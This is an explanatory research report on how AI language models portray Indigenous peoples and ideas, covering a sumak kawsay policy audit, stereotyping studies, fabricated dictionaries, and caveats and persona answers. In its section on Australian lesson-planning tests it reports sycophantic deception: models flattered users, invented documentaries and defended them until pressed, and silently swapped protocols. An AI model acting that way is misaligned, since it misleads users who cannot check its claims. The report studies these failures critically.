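"Public policy" ordinarily means what governments do, so an answer to a request for public policies that left out state instruments might be unhelpful. To show that the models were translating sumak kawsay, Rivas would need to show that they treated it differently from other ideas that distrust the state. He could have asked for public policies based on anarchism. If those answers also consisted of budgets and round tables, the cause would be the request for policy rather than anything specific to Indigenous thought. He could also have asked for policies on sustainable development. If that list nearly matched the one for sumak kawsay, it would have strongly supported his claim.

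The proposals may also be faithful to the source. Ecuador's constitution provides for Indigenous territorial districts and instructs the state to plan for sumak kawsay, so Claude's proposal follows the document that Rivas takes as his starting point. Rivas would presumably answer that the constitution is itself a liberal framework that absorbed the idea, a respectable view that many Kichwa critics of the government share. If so, the constitution translated sumak kawsay into liberal terms in 2008, and the models repeated that translation.

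Rivas measures the answers against one reading of sumak kawsay. Like Acosta and Gudynas, whom he cites, he treats it as an alternative to development as a whole. On the socialist reading, by contrast, sumak kawsay requires state planning. Although his article is about who gets to define Indigenous concepts, he cites none of the Kichwa writers who developed or defended the idea, such as Viteri Gualinga, Luis Macas or Nina Pacari.

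Rivas puts Claude's proposal for districts with their own legislative powers in the same category as an indicator to replace GDP. Judged by the Plan Amazanga, a Kichwa text, the districts come closer to sumak kawsay, because they concern who controls a territory and the plan made sumak kawsay depend on having one. The text was also an Indigenous organisation's plan, so planning is hardly foreign to sumak kawsay. The districts arguably meet Rivas's own condition for a legitimate translation, that the other framework should change the outcome.

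One author appears to have done all the reading, and the article reports no second coder. This matters less for the quotations, which anyone can check, than for the third and fourth patterns, which depend on interpretive judgments such as whether a phrase "neutralises" an idea. Rivas would not accept a second coder as a complete remedy, because he argues that what researchers recognise as translation depends on the frameworks they bring. He says that working from Quito helped him see it. Local knowledge does help, as the word "radical" shows. But if someone elsewhere repeated the audit and found nothing, Rivas could reply that they lacked the frameworks to see it.

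He also has no human answers for comparison. He could have given the same twelve prompts to Ecuadorian planners, economists and Kichwa organisations. If the planners also described sumak kawsay as a rival to development and then proposed indicators, the finding would be about policy writing in Ecuador. If the Kichwa organisations proposed something else, their answers would show what the models had left out. The article says little about what a good answer to the policy question would contain, except that it must not take the liberal state as its starting point.

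### His replies, and what would count against him

Rivas anticipates the objection that models can now search the web and find critical work from Latin America. He replies that translation happens when the model combines its sources into one answer. The model still has to select, order and rank what it found, and he expects the same logic to govern those steps. His reply is plausible but untested. A researcher could test it by giving a model the text of Viteri Gualinga's essay, asking for proposals based on it alone, and checking whether the model still proposed indicators and round tables.

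He makes a similar reply about open models, which developers publish for others to adapt. He grants that communities can widen what such a model can express by training it further on their own texts. But they do not control the original pretraining and alignment, and he predicts that assimilation and hierarchization would persist. He is also unimpressed by models from outside the English-speaking world, which he calls the same operation with another centre.

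He considers regional models and language tools for Indigenous peoples the most important counter-trend, because their makers compete over how a model is made. Even so, a team that imports its architecture, training methods and measures of success could end up with automated translation that is local only on the surface. Shahid's comparison offers a little support for this, since Falcon scored worse overall than GPT-4 despite its regional origin and some Arabic training data. But Falcon was also far smaller, which could explain the difference by itself, and Shahid tested it only in English.

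Rivas names three results that would weaken his thesis. First, models with regional governance, training texts and alignment could answer comparable questions without producing the patterns. Second, Indigenous formulations could survive ordinary conversation without conversion. Third, a model could actually do foreignizing translation instead of simulating it. The first is a proper test, though its result would still depend on who reads the answers. The third is much harder to use because he gives no rule for telling a real case from a simulated one, so he could dismiss even an answer based on sumak kawsay throughout as a better imitation.

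No one seems to have replicated the study or published a response yet. *De la propaganda al cibercontrol* (Torrico Villanueva, Fuentes Navarro and Varão, 2026), the introduction to the same issue of Chasqui, summarises the article's aims without assessing them. Chasqui accepted the article only on 20 August 2026, so other researchers have had little time to respond. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have replaced the models Rivas tested with newer ones. Rivas argues that being tied to a particular date does not weaken critical research. His quotations record what three assistants wrote in April 2026, but they cannot show what the current assistants would write. Repeating the audit would take only 36 answers.

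## Do models romanticize Indigenous peoples or merge them into one?

Researchers have found that models both romanticize Indigenous peoples and merge them into one in stories and pictures. They have hardly looked for either problem in descriptions of Indigenous government, apart from Rivas's small audit, which reports what he calls folklorization. The best-known measurements date from 2023, and companies have since replaced the models tested.

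Scholars have argued for more than thirty years about whether the record supports the belief that Indigenous peoples are born conservationists.

### The ecological noble savage

*Evaluating Machine Perception of Indigeneity* defines the "noble savage" myth as the portrayal of Indigenous peoples as simple but morally pure and in idyllic harmony with nature. The conservation biologist Kent Redford attacked the environmental version of this myth in a 1991 essay, "The Ecologically Noble Savage", in response to environmentalists who held up Amazonian peoples as natural conservers. He pointed out that people had altered the Amazon forest long before Europeans arrived, and that their low-impact methods worked where populations were small, land was plentiful and markets were far away. Redford did not blame anyone for giving up those methods, and he argued that expecting Indigenous people to keep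 them denied them the right to change as other people do.

The anthropologist Shepard Krech made a similar case for North America in *The Ecological Indian* (1999). His best-known example of the stereotype is a 1971 television advertisement against pollution, in which a man in buckskin, played by an actor of Italian descent, sheds a tear over litter. Krech then cited historical evidence that hunters who drove bison over cliffs sometimes killed far more than they could use, and that hunters who supplied the fur and hide trade depleted beaver and deer. He accepted that Native people knew a great deal about the animals they hunted, but noted that some also believed an animal killed with proper respect would return, which gave them little reason to limit their kills.

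Many Native scholars objected, and Vine Deloria Jr., a Standing Rock Sioux writer, was among the book's sharpest critics. Critics commonly complained that Krech faulted people of earlier centuries for not meeting a modern definition of conservation, and that much of the depletion he described came from hunting for European markets. Commercial hide hunters, most of them white, finished off the great bison herds in the 1870s and 1880s. Critics also feared that opponents of treaty hunting and fishing rights would use the book. These replies do not refute the evidence about bison drives or beaver, but they show that it supports few conclusions about Native peoples in general, since it concerns particular hunters under particular pressures.

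Paul Nadasdy, an anthropologist who worked with the Kluane First Nation in Canada's Yukon, argued in a 2005 article that people who praise Indigenous people as environmentalists and people who debunk that image make the same mistake. Both judge Indigenous people by environmentalism, a set of ideas that came from elsewhere. For example, many conservationists approve of catch-and-release fishing because the fish usually survives. Many Kluane people consider it disrespectful, since the fish has offered itself and the angler is playing with it. Their refusal to release a fish is about what people owe to animals, so it is neither a failure at conservation nor a purer form of it.

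An answer can therefore avoid the stereotype and still describe a people badly. If an answer corrects "they lived in harmony with nature" by adding bison drives and overhunting, it reaches a different verdict but still judges the people by an outside standard.

### A speech and a statistic

The stereotype also spreads through quotations and figures that anyone can check. Medina's Bolivian anthology includes an environmental letter supposedly written by Chief Seattle, the Duwamish and Suquamish leader. Seattle did give a speech in the 1850s, when the United States was acquiring his people's land. The earliest printed version is a reconstruction that Henry Smith, a doctor, published in a Seattle newspaper in 1887, from notes he said he had made at the time of the speech. It is mainly about the decline of Seattle's people and their tie to the ground where their dead are buried.

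Ted Perry wrote the environmental version as the script for *Home*, a film that a Southern Baptist broadcasting agency released in 1972. The producers did not credit him, and audiences took the words for Seattle's own. Posters, a bestselling children's book and politicians' speeches then repeated them. In the script, Seattle says he has seen a thousand buffalo rotting on the prairie after white men shot them from a train. The historical Seattle lived on Puget Sound, hundreds of miles from the great herds, and died in 1866, three years before the first transcontinental railway opened. The script therefore romanticizes Seattle and also merges his people with those of the Plains, by giving their experience to a leader from a salmon-fishing coast.

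The statistic is the claim that Indigenous peoples protect 80% of the world's biodiversity. A 2008 World Bank report by Claudia Sobrevila helped spread it, though the report said only that Indigenous territories coincide with areas that hold 80% of biodiversity. Later versions turned this claim about location into one about protection. In 2024 Álvaro Fernández-Llamazares and colleagues, some of them Indigenous, reported in *Nature* that there was no evidence for the figure. Biologists have not described most species, let alone mapped them against land claims, and biodiversity has no single unit in which 80% of it could be measured. The group supported Indigenous land rights and worried that a baseless number would discredit the sound evidence for those rights.

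Some of that sound evidence comes from Stephen Garnett and colleagues, who estimated in 2018 that Indigenous peoples manage or hold rights to about a quarter of the world's land. This land overlaps with about 40% of the world's protected areas and ecologically intact landscapes. The Brazilian mapping project MapBiomas found that Indigenous territories lost about 1% of their native vegetation between 1990 and 2020, while private land lost about 20%. That comparison exaggerates the effect of Indigenous management, because many of the territories are far from roads and markets. Researchers who compare Indigenous land with similar unprotected land find a smaller difference. Jocelyne Sze and colleagues (2022) studied the whole tropics this way and estimated that deforestation was about a fifth lower on Indigenous land.

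Legal control may explain part of this. Kathryn Baragwanath and Ella Bayi (2020) found that deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon fell only once Indigenous territories had full property rights. Ariel BenYishay and colleagues (2017) found no effect from formalising land rights in the same region, so the question remains open. Still, an effect that depends on legal title would be hard to attribute to an inborn harmony with nature. An accurate answer can say that forests on Indigenous land often fare better than comparable forests elsewhere, but it should name the region and the comparison, and omit the 80% figure.

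### Stories from 2023

The largest body of evidence on how models portray Indigenous people comes from very short stories. In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) collected 500,000 of them between August and November 2023 from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2, which were then their companies' leading models. Each model answered each of 100 prompts 1,000 times. The prompts described ordinary American scenes at school, at work or between friends, siblings and partners, and called the characters "American" without mentioning race. Each scene had a neutral version, such as a student who excels in class, and a version that gave one character power over another, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one.

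For most groups, the researchers estimated race from first names, using the names and self-reported race of 27 million Florida voters. This barely worked for Indigenous characters, because the models almost never used a name for which more than a tenth of the voters who had it would have identified as American Indian or Alaska Native. Many Native Americans have names like Sarah or John, so the method would have missed Indigenous characters with such names. The researchers therefore searched the stories for terms such as "Native American" and for the names of particular nations, most of which never appeared.

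"Native American" appeared 109 times, or about once in every 4,600 stories. In 68 cases it referred only to a historical topic that pupils were studying. In 19 stories a Native American character had the more powerful role, and in 18 of those the character taught someone an old-fashioned hobby. In one story by ChatGPT 4, Dale, "a Native American", teaches his friend Jon from New York to make dreamcatchers under an ancient oak, with sacred feathers and tales of his ancestors. The story is generic as well as romantic, because it doesn't name Dale's nation and features dreamcatchers, which began with the Ojibwe and became a general symbol of Native identity only in the twentieth century.

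"Inuit" appeared 13 times, always in the weaker role, and 12 of these stories were about a sick patient. In one by ChatGPT 4, an American doctor called James treats an unnamed Inuit elder by lantern light in a remote Alaskan village, despite "communication barriers" and "unfamiliar cultural practices". The elder never speaks and shows his thanks with a smile. Shieh and colleagues read him as a noble savage, a figure who is revered yet treated as uncivilised, and they point out that the foreign-sounding village is in the United States.

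The prompt partly explains the sick patients, because anyone who appears opposite a doctor in a story about critical care will be ill. The absence of any Inuit doctor, mentor or star student from half a million stories is more telling. The counts are also very small, and two of the researchers did the interpretive coding themselves. The firmest result is therefore the near-absence of Indigenous people from stories about everyday American life. Nearly all of the few who do appear belong to the past or the remote north, but this finding rests on fewer than 150 mentions.

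### What happens when the prompt says "indigenous"

Cecilia Delgado Solorzano and Carlos Toxtli of Clemson University tried the opposite approach in *Evaluating Machine Perception of Indigeneity*. In 2023 they asked ChatGPT to complete sentences such as "In a subway, the indigenous person ..." in 30 ways each. They used three settings and repeated each prompt with a white person, which produced 180 sentences.

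| Setting | Stereotyped sentences about the Indigenous person | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fields | 80% | Harvesting medicinal plants "handed down for generations" |
| Technology store | 26% | Browsing hand-woven blankets with "unique tribal patterns" |
| Subway | 93% | Standing out among commuters in "bright ceremonial attire" |

ChatGPT was also told the white characters' ethnicity, but it had them do ordinary things in all three places. This answers the possible objection that any writer who is told a character's ethnicity will try to make it matter to the story. The subway result is the most striking, because a costume made least sense in a modern city. Most of the technology store sentences were unremarkable, perhaps because the setting gave the character something obvious to do.

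The percentages are less exact than they look. ChatGPT described the common stereotypes and then used them to label its own sentences, and a human label settled disagreements. The human and machine labels agreed closely, but both were based on the same idea of what a stereotype is. Each set of 30 sentences came from a single request for variations, and a model that has to produce 30 different things for someone to do on a train will include unusual ones. The prompt also referred to "the indigenous person" without naming a particular people. That wording invites a composite figure, so the test could not show whether ChatGPT would have written differently about a Mohawk or a Māori commuter.

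### What newer tests show

No newer test repeats either study for Indigenous peoples on current models, but several partly overlap with them. In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, every prompt contained the word "American", so the models might simply have been writing the American stories users seemed to want. Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, using 292,500 new stories from GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. Their prompts replaced "American" with one of 195 countries, as in "a star student from Iran". The bias towards the United States persisted. In the older stories, characters from less powerful countries were over fifty times more likely to appear in the weaker role than in the stronger one.

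The new stories rarely included a second nationality, and only 172 had a foreign character to analyse. The paper also classifies characters by country, so a Kichwa character would count as Ecuadorian. Its findings make it less likely that the 2023 results were merely a response to the word "American", but they do not update the figures for Indigenous characters.

A broader test suggests that the problem did not end with the 2023 models. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) collected more than 650,000 stories from 23 leading models in ten languages. They note that recent models do very well on the usual bias tests, which ask a model to recognise a stereotype or finish a set sentence. But when the same models wrote freely, they produced harmful stereotypes, which varied with the language of the prompt. A model that can explain what is wrong with the noble savage stereotype may therefore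 still use it in a story. Rivas saw a similar gap in the policy answers on sumak kawsay.

The clearest newer evidence on Indigenous peoples in particular comes from generated images. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* examined pictures by the image model Stable Diffusion of people cooking, hiking, working and relaxing at home, with 25 images for each prompt. Americans, Britons and Australians wore clothes that suited the activity. When the word "Indigenous" was added to the prompt, Americans and Australians appeared in traditional dress and headgear whatever they were doing. Even when a prompt asked for people wearing caps, the model drew Indigenous Americans with feathers, though it drew Americans in caps.

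The researchers also measured this tendency by country, comparing images of people doing an activity with plain images of people from the same country. A score near 1 meant the activity hardly changed the picture. The average was 0.40 for the three wealthy English-speaking countries and 0.74 for thirteen countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Papua New Guinea, where most people are Indigenous, scored highest at 0.88. The researchers did not calculate scores for Indigenous Americans or Australians, and they present their findings on those groups as their own reading of the images. But the caps are easy to check by eye, and they show a stereotype overriding an explicit instruction.

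Some stereotypes in the newer tests are unflattering. In *Stereotypically Yours*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) told three models to play companions of different races, then gave each companion two questionnaires that psychologists use to measure aggression and submissiveness in people. The prompts did not mention temperament. In the two open-weight models, Ministral-14B and Qwen 3.5-9B, companions playing Indigenous men scored higher on aggression than those playing white men. The third model, GPT-5-nano, did not show this pattern. Questionnaire scores are limited evidence of how a model behaves in conversation, and weaker evidence of how it describes a political system. Still, the result makes "models romanticize Indigenous peoples" too simple as a general claim.

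American entertainment has long presented both hostile and admiring images of Native Americans. Hanson and Kugel describe how Buffalo Bill's Wild West show staged scalpings for audiences in several countries, while an early silent film praised as progressive presented Native Americans as helpless. Neither image includes a council that debates a question and reaches a decision, and in a description of government that omission matters more than whether the tone is kind.

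### Do models merge distinct peoples?

There is less measured evidence on merging, and expert warnings are more common. Some of the measured evidence comes from the image study, in which Stable Diffusion gave feathered headgear to Indigenous people from both the United States and Australia, though each country has hundreds of Indigenous peoples with their own dress. The paper also cites 2024 work by a different Wang and colleagues, who observed AI tools misidentifying the names of tribes and showing only a surface-level understanding of tribal cultures.

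In early 2026, Donita Large, a Cree singer-songwriter in Canada, found an online article about her new album illustrated with a picture of a different woman. According to CityNews' *Edmonton Cree musician calls out stereotypical AI image of her* (2026), the picture was AI-generated and unlabelled. A second, transparent figure in the background wore a beaded headpiece and what Large called other "pan-Indigenous" accessories. Photographs of Large were easy to find. She objected that the image presented Indigenous people as belonging only to history, and that a news article had presented the stereotype as fact. The publisher took the article down but, by her account, did not apologize. One image cannot show how often this happens, but this one both romanticizes Indigenous peoples and merges them into one, as does the speech that Perry wrote for Seattle.

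Tamika Worrell and colleagues, who teach Indigenous Studies at university, raise the same concern. They list the homogenisation of Indigenous identities among the risks of ChatGPT, nicknamed "Uncle Chatty Gee", along with inaccuracy, misappropriation and settler-colonial bias. They describe three classroom cases in which students examined the technology critically and worked together on Indigenous content. They want teachers to build critical literacy rather than rely on punishment, and doubt that AI output can replace the relationships on which Indigenous education depends. The cases illustrate ways of teaching and were not designed to count how often ChatGPT merges peoples, so the warning rests on professional experience, much as it does in the Australian lesson-planning trials reported in The Point.

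Shani Gwin, a Métis entrepreneur in Edmonton, once worked in government communications, where she often had to check material about Indigenous people for misinformation. She has since worked with elders and community members on an AI tool that flags inaccurate or racist statements in text. She told CityNews in *‘Create change:’ Why these Indigenous entrepreneurs are leaning into AI* (2026) that much of the Indigenous history online "is from a colonized perspective" and "not validated by us". Her remark is about accuracy in general, and a text that corrected every colonial error about the Métis could still describe them in terms that would also fit the Inuit.

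### Invented words

Fabrication is a related fault that is easy to confuse with merging. Laurie McLeod-Shabogesic, who coordinates work on Anishinaabemowin (the Ojibwe language) for the Anishinabek Nation in Ontario, ordered a language book from Amazon and concluded that AI had generated its content. Academica's *How AI impacts Indigenous language learning resources, intellectual property* reports that the translations were so inaccurate that learners could not use the book. Sellers offer similar books for Plains Cree, Inuktitut and Yurok under invented authors' names.

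The linguist Antti Arppe, in *AI – Artificial Idiocy, not Intelligence*, a working report from the University of Alberta, checked the opening entries of such a series for Plains Cree. Five of the first eight verbs were entirely wrong, and so were three of the seven nouns he examined. *Amisk*, which means "beaver", appeared as "time", and the word for "and" appeared as "thing". The example sentences contained some real Cree words but ignored Cree grammar, for instance by using separate pronouns where Cree marks the person on the verb.

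Arppe could not prove that a model had written the books. He inferred it because GPT-4o mini, a small version of ChatGPT, gave him very similar lists when he asked for common Cree verbs. The model correctly translated *mīcisow* as "to eat" in one list, but in another it gave the word as an adjective meaning "good". Arppe's sample was small, and he chose it to persuade Amazon to withdraw the books, but a dictionary that gets most of its first eight verbs wrong is unreliable.

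Arppe found wrong meanings and strings of letters that looked like Cree, but did not find Ojibwe or Inuktitut words in their place, so these errors are not strictly evidence of merging. The merging happens in the business, which uses the same format for Cree, Yurok, Sanskrit and Norn, a dead language of Orkney and Shetland. A fabricated description of a council could similarly put real titles and place names in an order that most users would accept but that someone who knew the institution would immediately recognise as nonsense.

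### The name-swap check

A reader can test a description for merging without any software. Replace the people's name with another people's and see whether the paragraph still reads as true. This sentence was composed for the purpose, and no model produced it:

> Haudenosaunee governance rests on consensus, respect for elders and a deep responsibility to the land and to future generations.

The sentence would still seem right if "Māori" or "Kichwa" replaced "Haudenosaunee." It is not false about the Haudenosaunee, whose chiefs do have to agree and keep the coming generations in view. But a reader learns nothing from it that would distinguish their government from the other two.

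A second composed sentence, unlike the first, becomes wrong when another people's name is swapped in, because it includes the specific details a reader came for: "The Haudenosaunee chiefs debate in three groups, and the women who hold a chief's title can have him removed after repeated warnings." Māori have no such council, and a rangatira does not hold office on those terms. The sentence would also be wrong about the Kichwa.

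The test is harder when the replacement is a neighbouring people. Almost any detail will distinguish Māori institutions from Haudenosaunee ones. But the Wendat, neighbours of the Haudenosaunee, also had a confederacy of nations and traced clans through the mother, so a sentence that mentions only those features would fit either people. For tikanga, the most demanding swap is between two hapū, because practice often differs at that level. Swapping in a European nation tests whether the claim would be accepted without specifics or evidence. Few editors would print "Danish governance rests on respect for elders and a deep responsibility to the land" without asking which Danes and which century it describes, and what the evidence is.

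Some sentences should still read as true after the swap, such as a statement that colonial governments took land from all three peoples. The problem is an answer in which every sentence does. The check also doesn't measure accuracy. Arppe's dictionary entries would pass it easily, because no other language has those words with those meanings either. Nor does it detect romanticization, since a writer can idealise one people in great detail, getting every title right and leaving out every war. The result also depends on the reader. Someone who knows little about the Kichwa will accept almost anything about them, so sentences that still seem true after the swap should be looked up.

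## When do models add caveats, defer or refuse, and when do they speak as Indigenous people?

When a user asks about an Indigenous people, a model can describe them plainly, add a warning, refer the user to someone else or decline to answer. If asked, it can also write "we" and "our" as though it belonged to that people.

Researchers have published examples of this behaviour, mostly from ChatGPT and mostly from Australia. None of these studies measured how often a model adds a caveat, defers to the community or refuses when users ask about the Haudenosaunee, tikanga or sumak kawsay. Related research is scarce too. For *Indigenous Knowledges and Perspectives in the Age of GenAI* (2025), reviewers searched for peer-reviewed studies of how generative AI in higher education affects Indigenous communities and found none, so they changed their criteria and used seven journals and material published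 outside journals.

### Five kinds of caution

"Hedging" is too broad a word here because it covers several kinds of response that give the user different things. The examples in this table are illustrations, not model outputs.

| Act | Example |
|---|---|
| Attributing a view | "Carlos Viteri Gualinga wrote in 2002 that Indigenous societies have no concept of development." |
| Stating uncertainty | "Proposed dates for the founding of the Haudenosaunee Confederacy range from over a thousand years ago to about 1600." |
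| Noting diversity within a people | "On some marae only men give formal speeches, while others let women speak." |
| Referring the user to the community | "Only the iwi that declared this rāhui can tell you whether it still applies." |
| Refusing | "I can't write a Welcome to Country, because only an elder can give one." |

Attribution gives the user a person to agree or argue with, and often a text to look up, but it can hide how many others share the view. For example, Newhouse's version of the Great Law puts the Mohawk chiefs at the head of the confederacy, and a reader who sees only his name will not learn that the Haudenosaunee Confederacy disagrees. If a model attributes Indigenous ideas but not Western ones, attribution also becomes the folklorization that Rivas described.

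A statement of uncertainty is useful when it specifies what is unsettled and why. "Accounts differ" could mean that experts disagree or that the model has little information. Historians disagree about when the Haudenosaunee Confederacy began. But a model may have no text about the kawa of one small marae, and a user who then reads "accounts differ" will wrongly conclude that people disagree about it.

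A caveat that practices differ between groups warns the user not to apply one group's practice to another. But it is very easy to write, and models can use it in place of describing the differences. For example, "Practices vary between iwi" is true of much tikanga but doesn't describe any of the variants. The caveat can also obscure what the groups share, such as the movement from tapu to noa when visitors arrive at a marae.

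Sometimes the only correct answer is to refer the user to someone else. A model has no way to determine whether a rāhui ended this morning, for example, unless it can find an announcement. But "ask the community" may not specify whom to ask. At Grand River, the user would have to choose between a hereditary council and an elected one, and that choice is what the two sides dispute.

The user may also have nobody to ask. *AI, Reconciliation, and Settler Teachers’ Mediated Morality* (Groten, Adams and Kowalchuk, 2024), a teaching case for students of information ethics, describes a teacher in Alberta who wants to include Plains Cree knowledge in a science unit on the stars. Alberta's professional standards require teachers to use resources that accurately reflect First Nations, Métis and Inuit. The teacher has no easy connection to local Indigenous communities, so they ask ChatGPT to help write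 Cree star stories, and a colleague later questions the ethics of this. The case quotes no output from ChatGPT, so it is not evidence about what the model writes. It does show that general advice to consult a community would not help a teacher who lacks that connection. The name of a Cree author, or of the person responsible for Indigenous education in the school district, would be far more helpful.

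A refusal makes clear that the user has not received what they asked for, and it can protect material that a community restricts. But if the model gives no reason, the user can't tell whether it refused because of a community protocol, a company policy or its own lack of knowledge. The refusal can also suggest that information is secret when it is available in public libraries.

### The Australian lesson-planning tests

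Australian teachers must include Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander histories and cultures across their teaching. More than half of those over 35 say they lack the confidence to do it, and many are afraid of doing the wrong thing. In *What teachers need to know before using AI for Indigenous education*, Alterator, Maddox and colleagues (2025) tested whether ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot could help. They moved from simple prompts to more complex ones, imitating teachers with different levels of knowledge of Indigenous protocols. Their article, published in The Point in December 2025, doesn't give the test dates or model versions. According to La Trobe University's *GenAI and teaching Indigenous history*, the research appeared in the British Journal of Sociology of Education.

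One request was for a Welcome to Country, a formal greeting that opens many Australian events and that only an elder can deliver. Anyone can give an Acknowledgement of Country, which recognises the traditional owners of a place. ChatGPT called the request "wonderful" and "respectful", then gave guidance for an Acknowledgement but still called it a Welcome. In effect, it declined to write a Welcome without telling the user. A teacher could have read the result aloud at a school assembly as a Welcome, breaking the protocol they were trying to follow.

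Copilot explained the difference correctly. It then added unrequested phrases, supposedly in an Indigenous language, to its Acknowledgement, but the words do not exist. When the researchers challenged the phrases, Copilot removed them without acknowledging the breach of protocol.

ChatGPT does not always answer this way. Alterator and colleagues write that it might instead warn the user that only an elder can deliver a Welcome, and offer a template for an Acknowledgement. The warning is correct, but some users may not get it. The researchers also object to the template, because an Acknowledgement should be personal and meaningful.

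The requests for lesson plans produced other errors. For a lesson on Indigenous Australians' experiences in the Second World War, ChatGPT listed documentaries that do not exist, with titles assembled from unrelated real ones. When the researchers questioned the list, it gave them detailed strategies for finding the films, and they had to probe persistently before it responded that the films did not exist. For the same lesson, one of the two models kept recommending a well-known but irrelevant text about the Stolen Generations, the children whom Australian authorities removed from their families. For a physics lesson, ChatGPT suggested comparing Indigenous perspectives with "scientific explanations of flight", as though Indigenous knowledge could not be scientific.

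The researchers also checked the outputs against two sets of questions that help Australian teachers choose resources. One is called YARNS, and the other comes from AIATSIS, the national institute for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander studies. Both cover who wrote a resource, whom it credits, and how it handles sensitive material. The outputs consistently failed, even on the basic requirements for attribution. According to La Trobe University's summary of the research, these tools often disconnect Indigenous knowledge from its authors and custodians. In Rivas's audit, the models did attribute sumak kawsay, but to a "worldview" and not to any named holder of the knowledge.

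Alterator and colleagues call the common fault "sycophantic deception", meaning that the models put the user's satisfaction ahead of accuracy and smoothed over mistakes instead of flagging them. ChatGPT's praise for the request and its advice on finding the imaginary documentaries both fit that description. Copilot's invented phrases fit it less well, because no one had asked for them and a model can make up words without flattering the user.

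The article doesn't give the number of prompts that went wrong, so its examples show what these assistants could do but not how often they did it. Most of the examples are easy to check, for instance by looking up whether a documentary exists. The more serious problem is that teachers who don't know the protocols, and so most need help, can't notice the errors.

### "Acting as an Indigenous person"

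One of the lesson plans told students to write from the perspective of an Indigenous person during the war and to "emphasise empathy". Alterator and colleagues warn that without a very well-informed teacher, this could easily produce racist portrayals and hurt Indigenous students. Models will attempt the same exercise when a user gives them a persona prompt, which tells them to answer as a certain kind of person.

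A page on a McMaster University blog, *Definition of Indigenous peoples*, reproduces three ChatGPT answers to the prompt "Acting as an Indigenous person, can you define what Indigenous peoples are?" The page doesn't assess the answers or give a date or model version, though the identifiers of the shared chats look like timestamps from January 2025.

Two of ChatGPT's three answers opened with "As an Indigenous person". One of these soon moved to "they" and "their", while the other kept the first person and referred to "our ancestors". None of the three named a nation, a language or a place. A Māori speaker's introduction, or pepeha, would have begun with such details. The two answers were written as if by someone who belonged to Indigenous peoples in general, but people belong to particular Indigenous peoples.

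The answer with the most first-person language also contained the best caveat, that Indigenous peoples are not monolithic and "we are diverse and represent many nations". But the next sentence returned to generalizing, beginning "What unites us is our resilience, our relationship with the Earth", much as GPT-4 did in Shahid's conversations about the Middle East.

ChatGPT wrote the remaining answer almost entirely in the third person, although the prompt was identical. It covers nearly the same topics as the others: original inhabitants, ancestral land, colonisation and self-determination. It also includes a point the others lack, that Indigenous peoples identify themselves as such and that their communities recognise them. The Indigenous persona therefore changed the pronouns and the speaker's apparent authority, but added very little information.

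Someone then asked ChatGPT to merge the three answers and keep all their important aspects. The merged text has no "I" or "we" and reads like an entry in a reference work, so anyone who saw it outside the conversation would find no trace of the persona. It keeps the claim that Indigenous peoples regard land as "a living entity". It drops self-identification and community recognition, which come first in the UN's list of features and would have ruled out ChatGPT as an Indigenous person.

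For *First Nation academics’ perspectives on misappropriating generative AI outputs* (2024), Australian researchers Morrison, McMaster and colleagues prompted ChatGPT 4.0 to take on the persona of a First Nations person, and interviewed seven First Nations academics about the opportunities and risks of such texts. The main worry in their preliminary findings, presented at a conference in November 2024, was scale. People have always misrepresented Indigenous knowledge, but a tool that writes quickly for many users encourages homogenization and makes harmful stereotypes more likely to spread.

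The same four researchers later studied their own reactions to texts that AI tools wrote when told to write as an Australian First Nations person, an instruction the researchers themselves call problematic. *Generative AI and Australian First Nations Representation* (McMaster, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) uses collaborative autoethnography, in which several people record their reactions to an experience and analyse them together. The researchers judged the texts to be often superficial, generalised and culturally insensitive. Their First Nations content analysis found that the texts tended to homogenise Australian First Nations identities, and they thought much of the content came from Western narratives.

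Autoethnography can explain why a text offends a reader who knows the culture, which a keyword count would miss. It can't establish how common the fault is, and four researchers who considered the prompt wrong from the start were unlikely to approve of the result. The McMaster University transcripts still support their description, because anyone can see that the answers name no specific Indigenous people. The prompt didn't name one either, which encourages a composite of different peoples, as "the indigenous person" did in the 2023 sentence-completion test. Asking for a Yolŋu or Noongar speaker might produce more detail, but it would also attribute invented words to a much smaller community.

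Bennett, Liddelow-Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Settler-colonial Cis-hetero Hegemony*, used a lighter instruction. They asked a ChatGPT-style chatbot a single question, "What is life's purpose?", and then gave it one of three commands to change its first answer.

| Command | What the answer focused on |
|---|---|
| None | Global impact, personal joy, continuous growth, inspiring others, creating a legacy |
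| "Indigenise response" | Nature, connection, community, ancestors, sharing knowledge |
| "Queer response" | Radical kindness, LGBTQ+ rights, inclusivity |
| "Indigenise and queer response" | A mixture of the earlier answers, loosely about cultural strength and queer liberation |

The researchers, who are Indigenous, queer, or both, compared the answers from their own positions. The queer answer was political throughout. The Indigenised answer placed Indigenous life entirely outside settler colonialism and did not mention sovereignty or self-determination. They argue that this shows the limits of such models for "community speaking for community", the principle that people should control their own narratives. They also treat the first answer as evidence, because it presented personal joy and legacy as the neutral default when nobody had asked for a Western or individualist response.

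Their criticism of the Indigenised answer is stronger when the subject is government than when it is ancestors or the purpose of life. Plenty of Indigenous teaching about the purpose of life does not mention colonisation, and the founding account of the Haudenosaunee is about a peace among neighbours. It would be odd to require every answer about ancestors to include a land claim. But leaving out colonisation and land claims would be a serious omission in a description of government, because writers from Sarayaku developed sumak kawsay while defending a territory, and much of the argument about tikanga today is about the powers of the state.

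All three of ChatGPT's answers on the McMaster University page, however, mention sovereignty and either colonisation or colonialism. Asking who Indigenous peoples are seems to prompt political language that asking about life's purpose does not, although different model versions could also explain the contrast. A single exchange is not enough to establish whether models depoliticise Indigenous peoples.

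Some people have a reasonable purpose in asking a model to speak as an Indigenous person. A novelist may need dialogue, and a student may want an explanation that doesn't keep repeating "Māori believe". But a model can explain an idea from within a tradition without claiming to belong to the people who hold it. The Indigenous data sovereignty movement has much to say about the moral question of whether anyone should generate speech in an Indigenous persona at all.

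### What the developers' rules ask for

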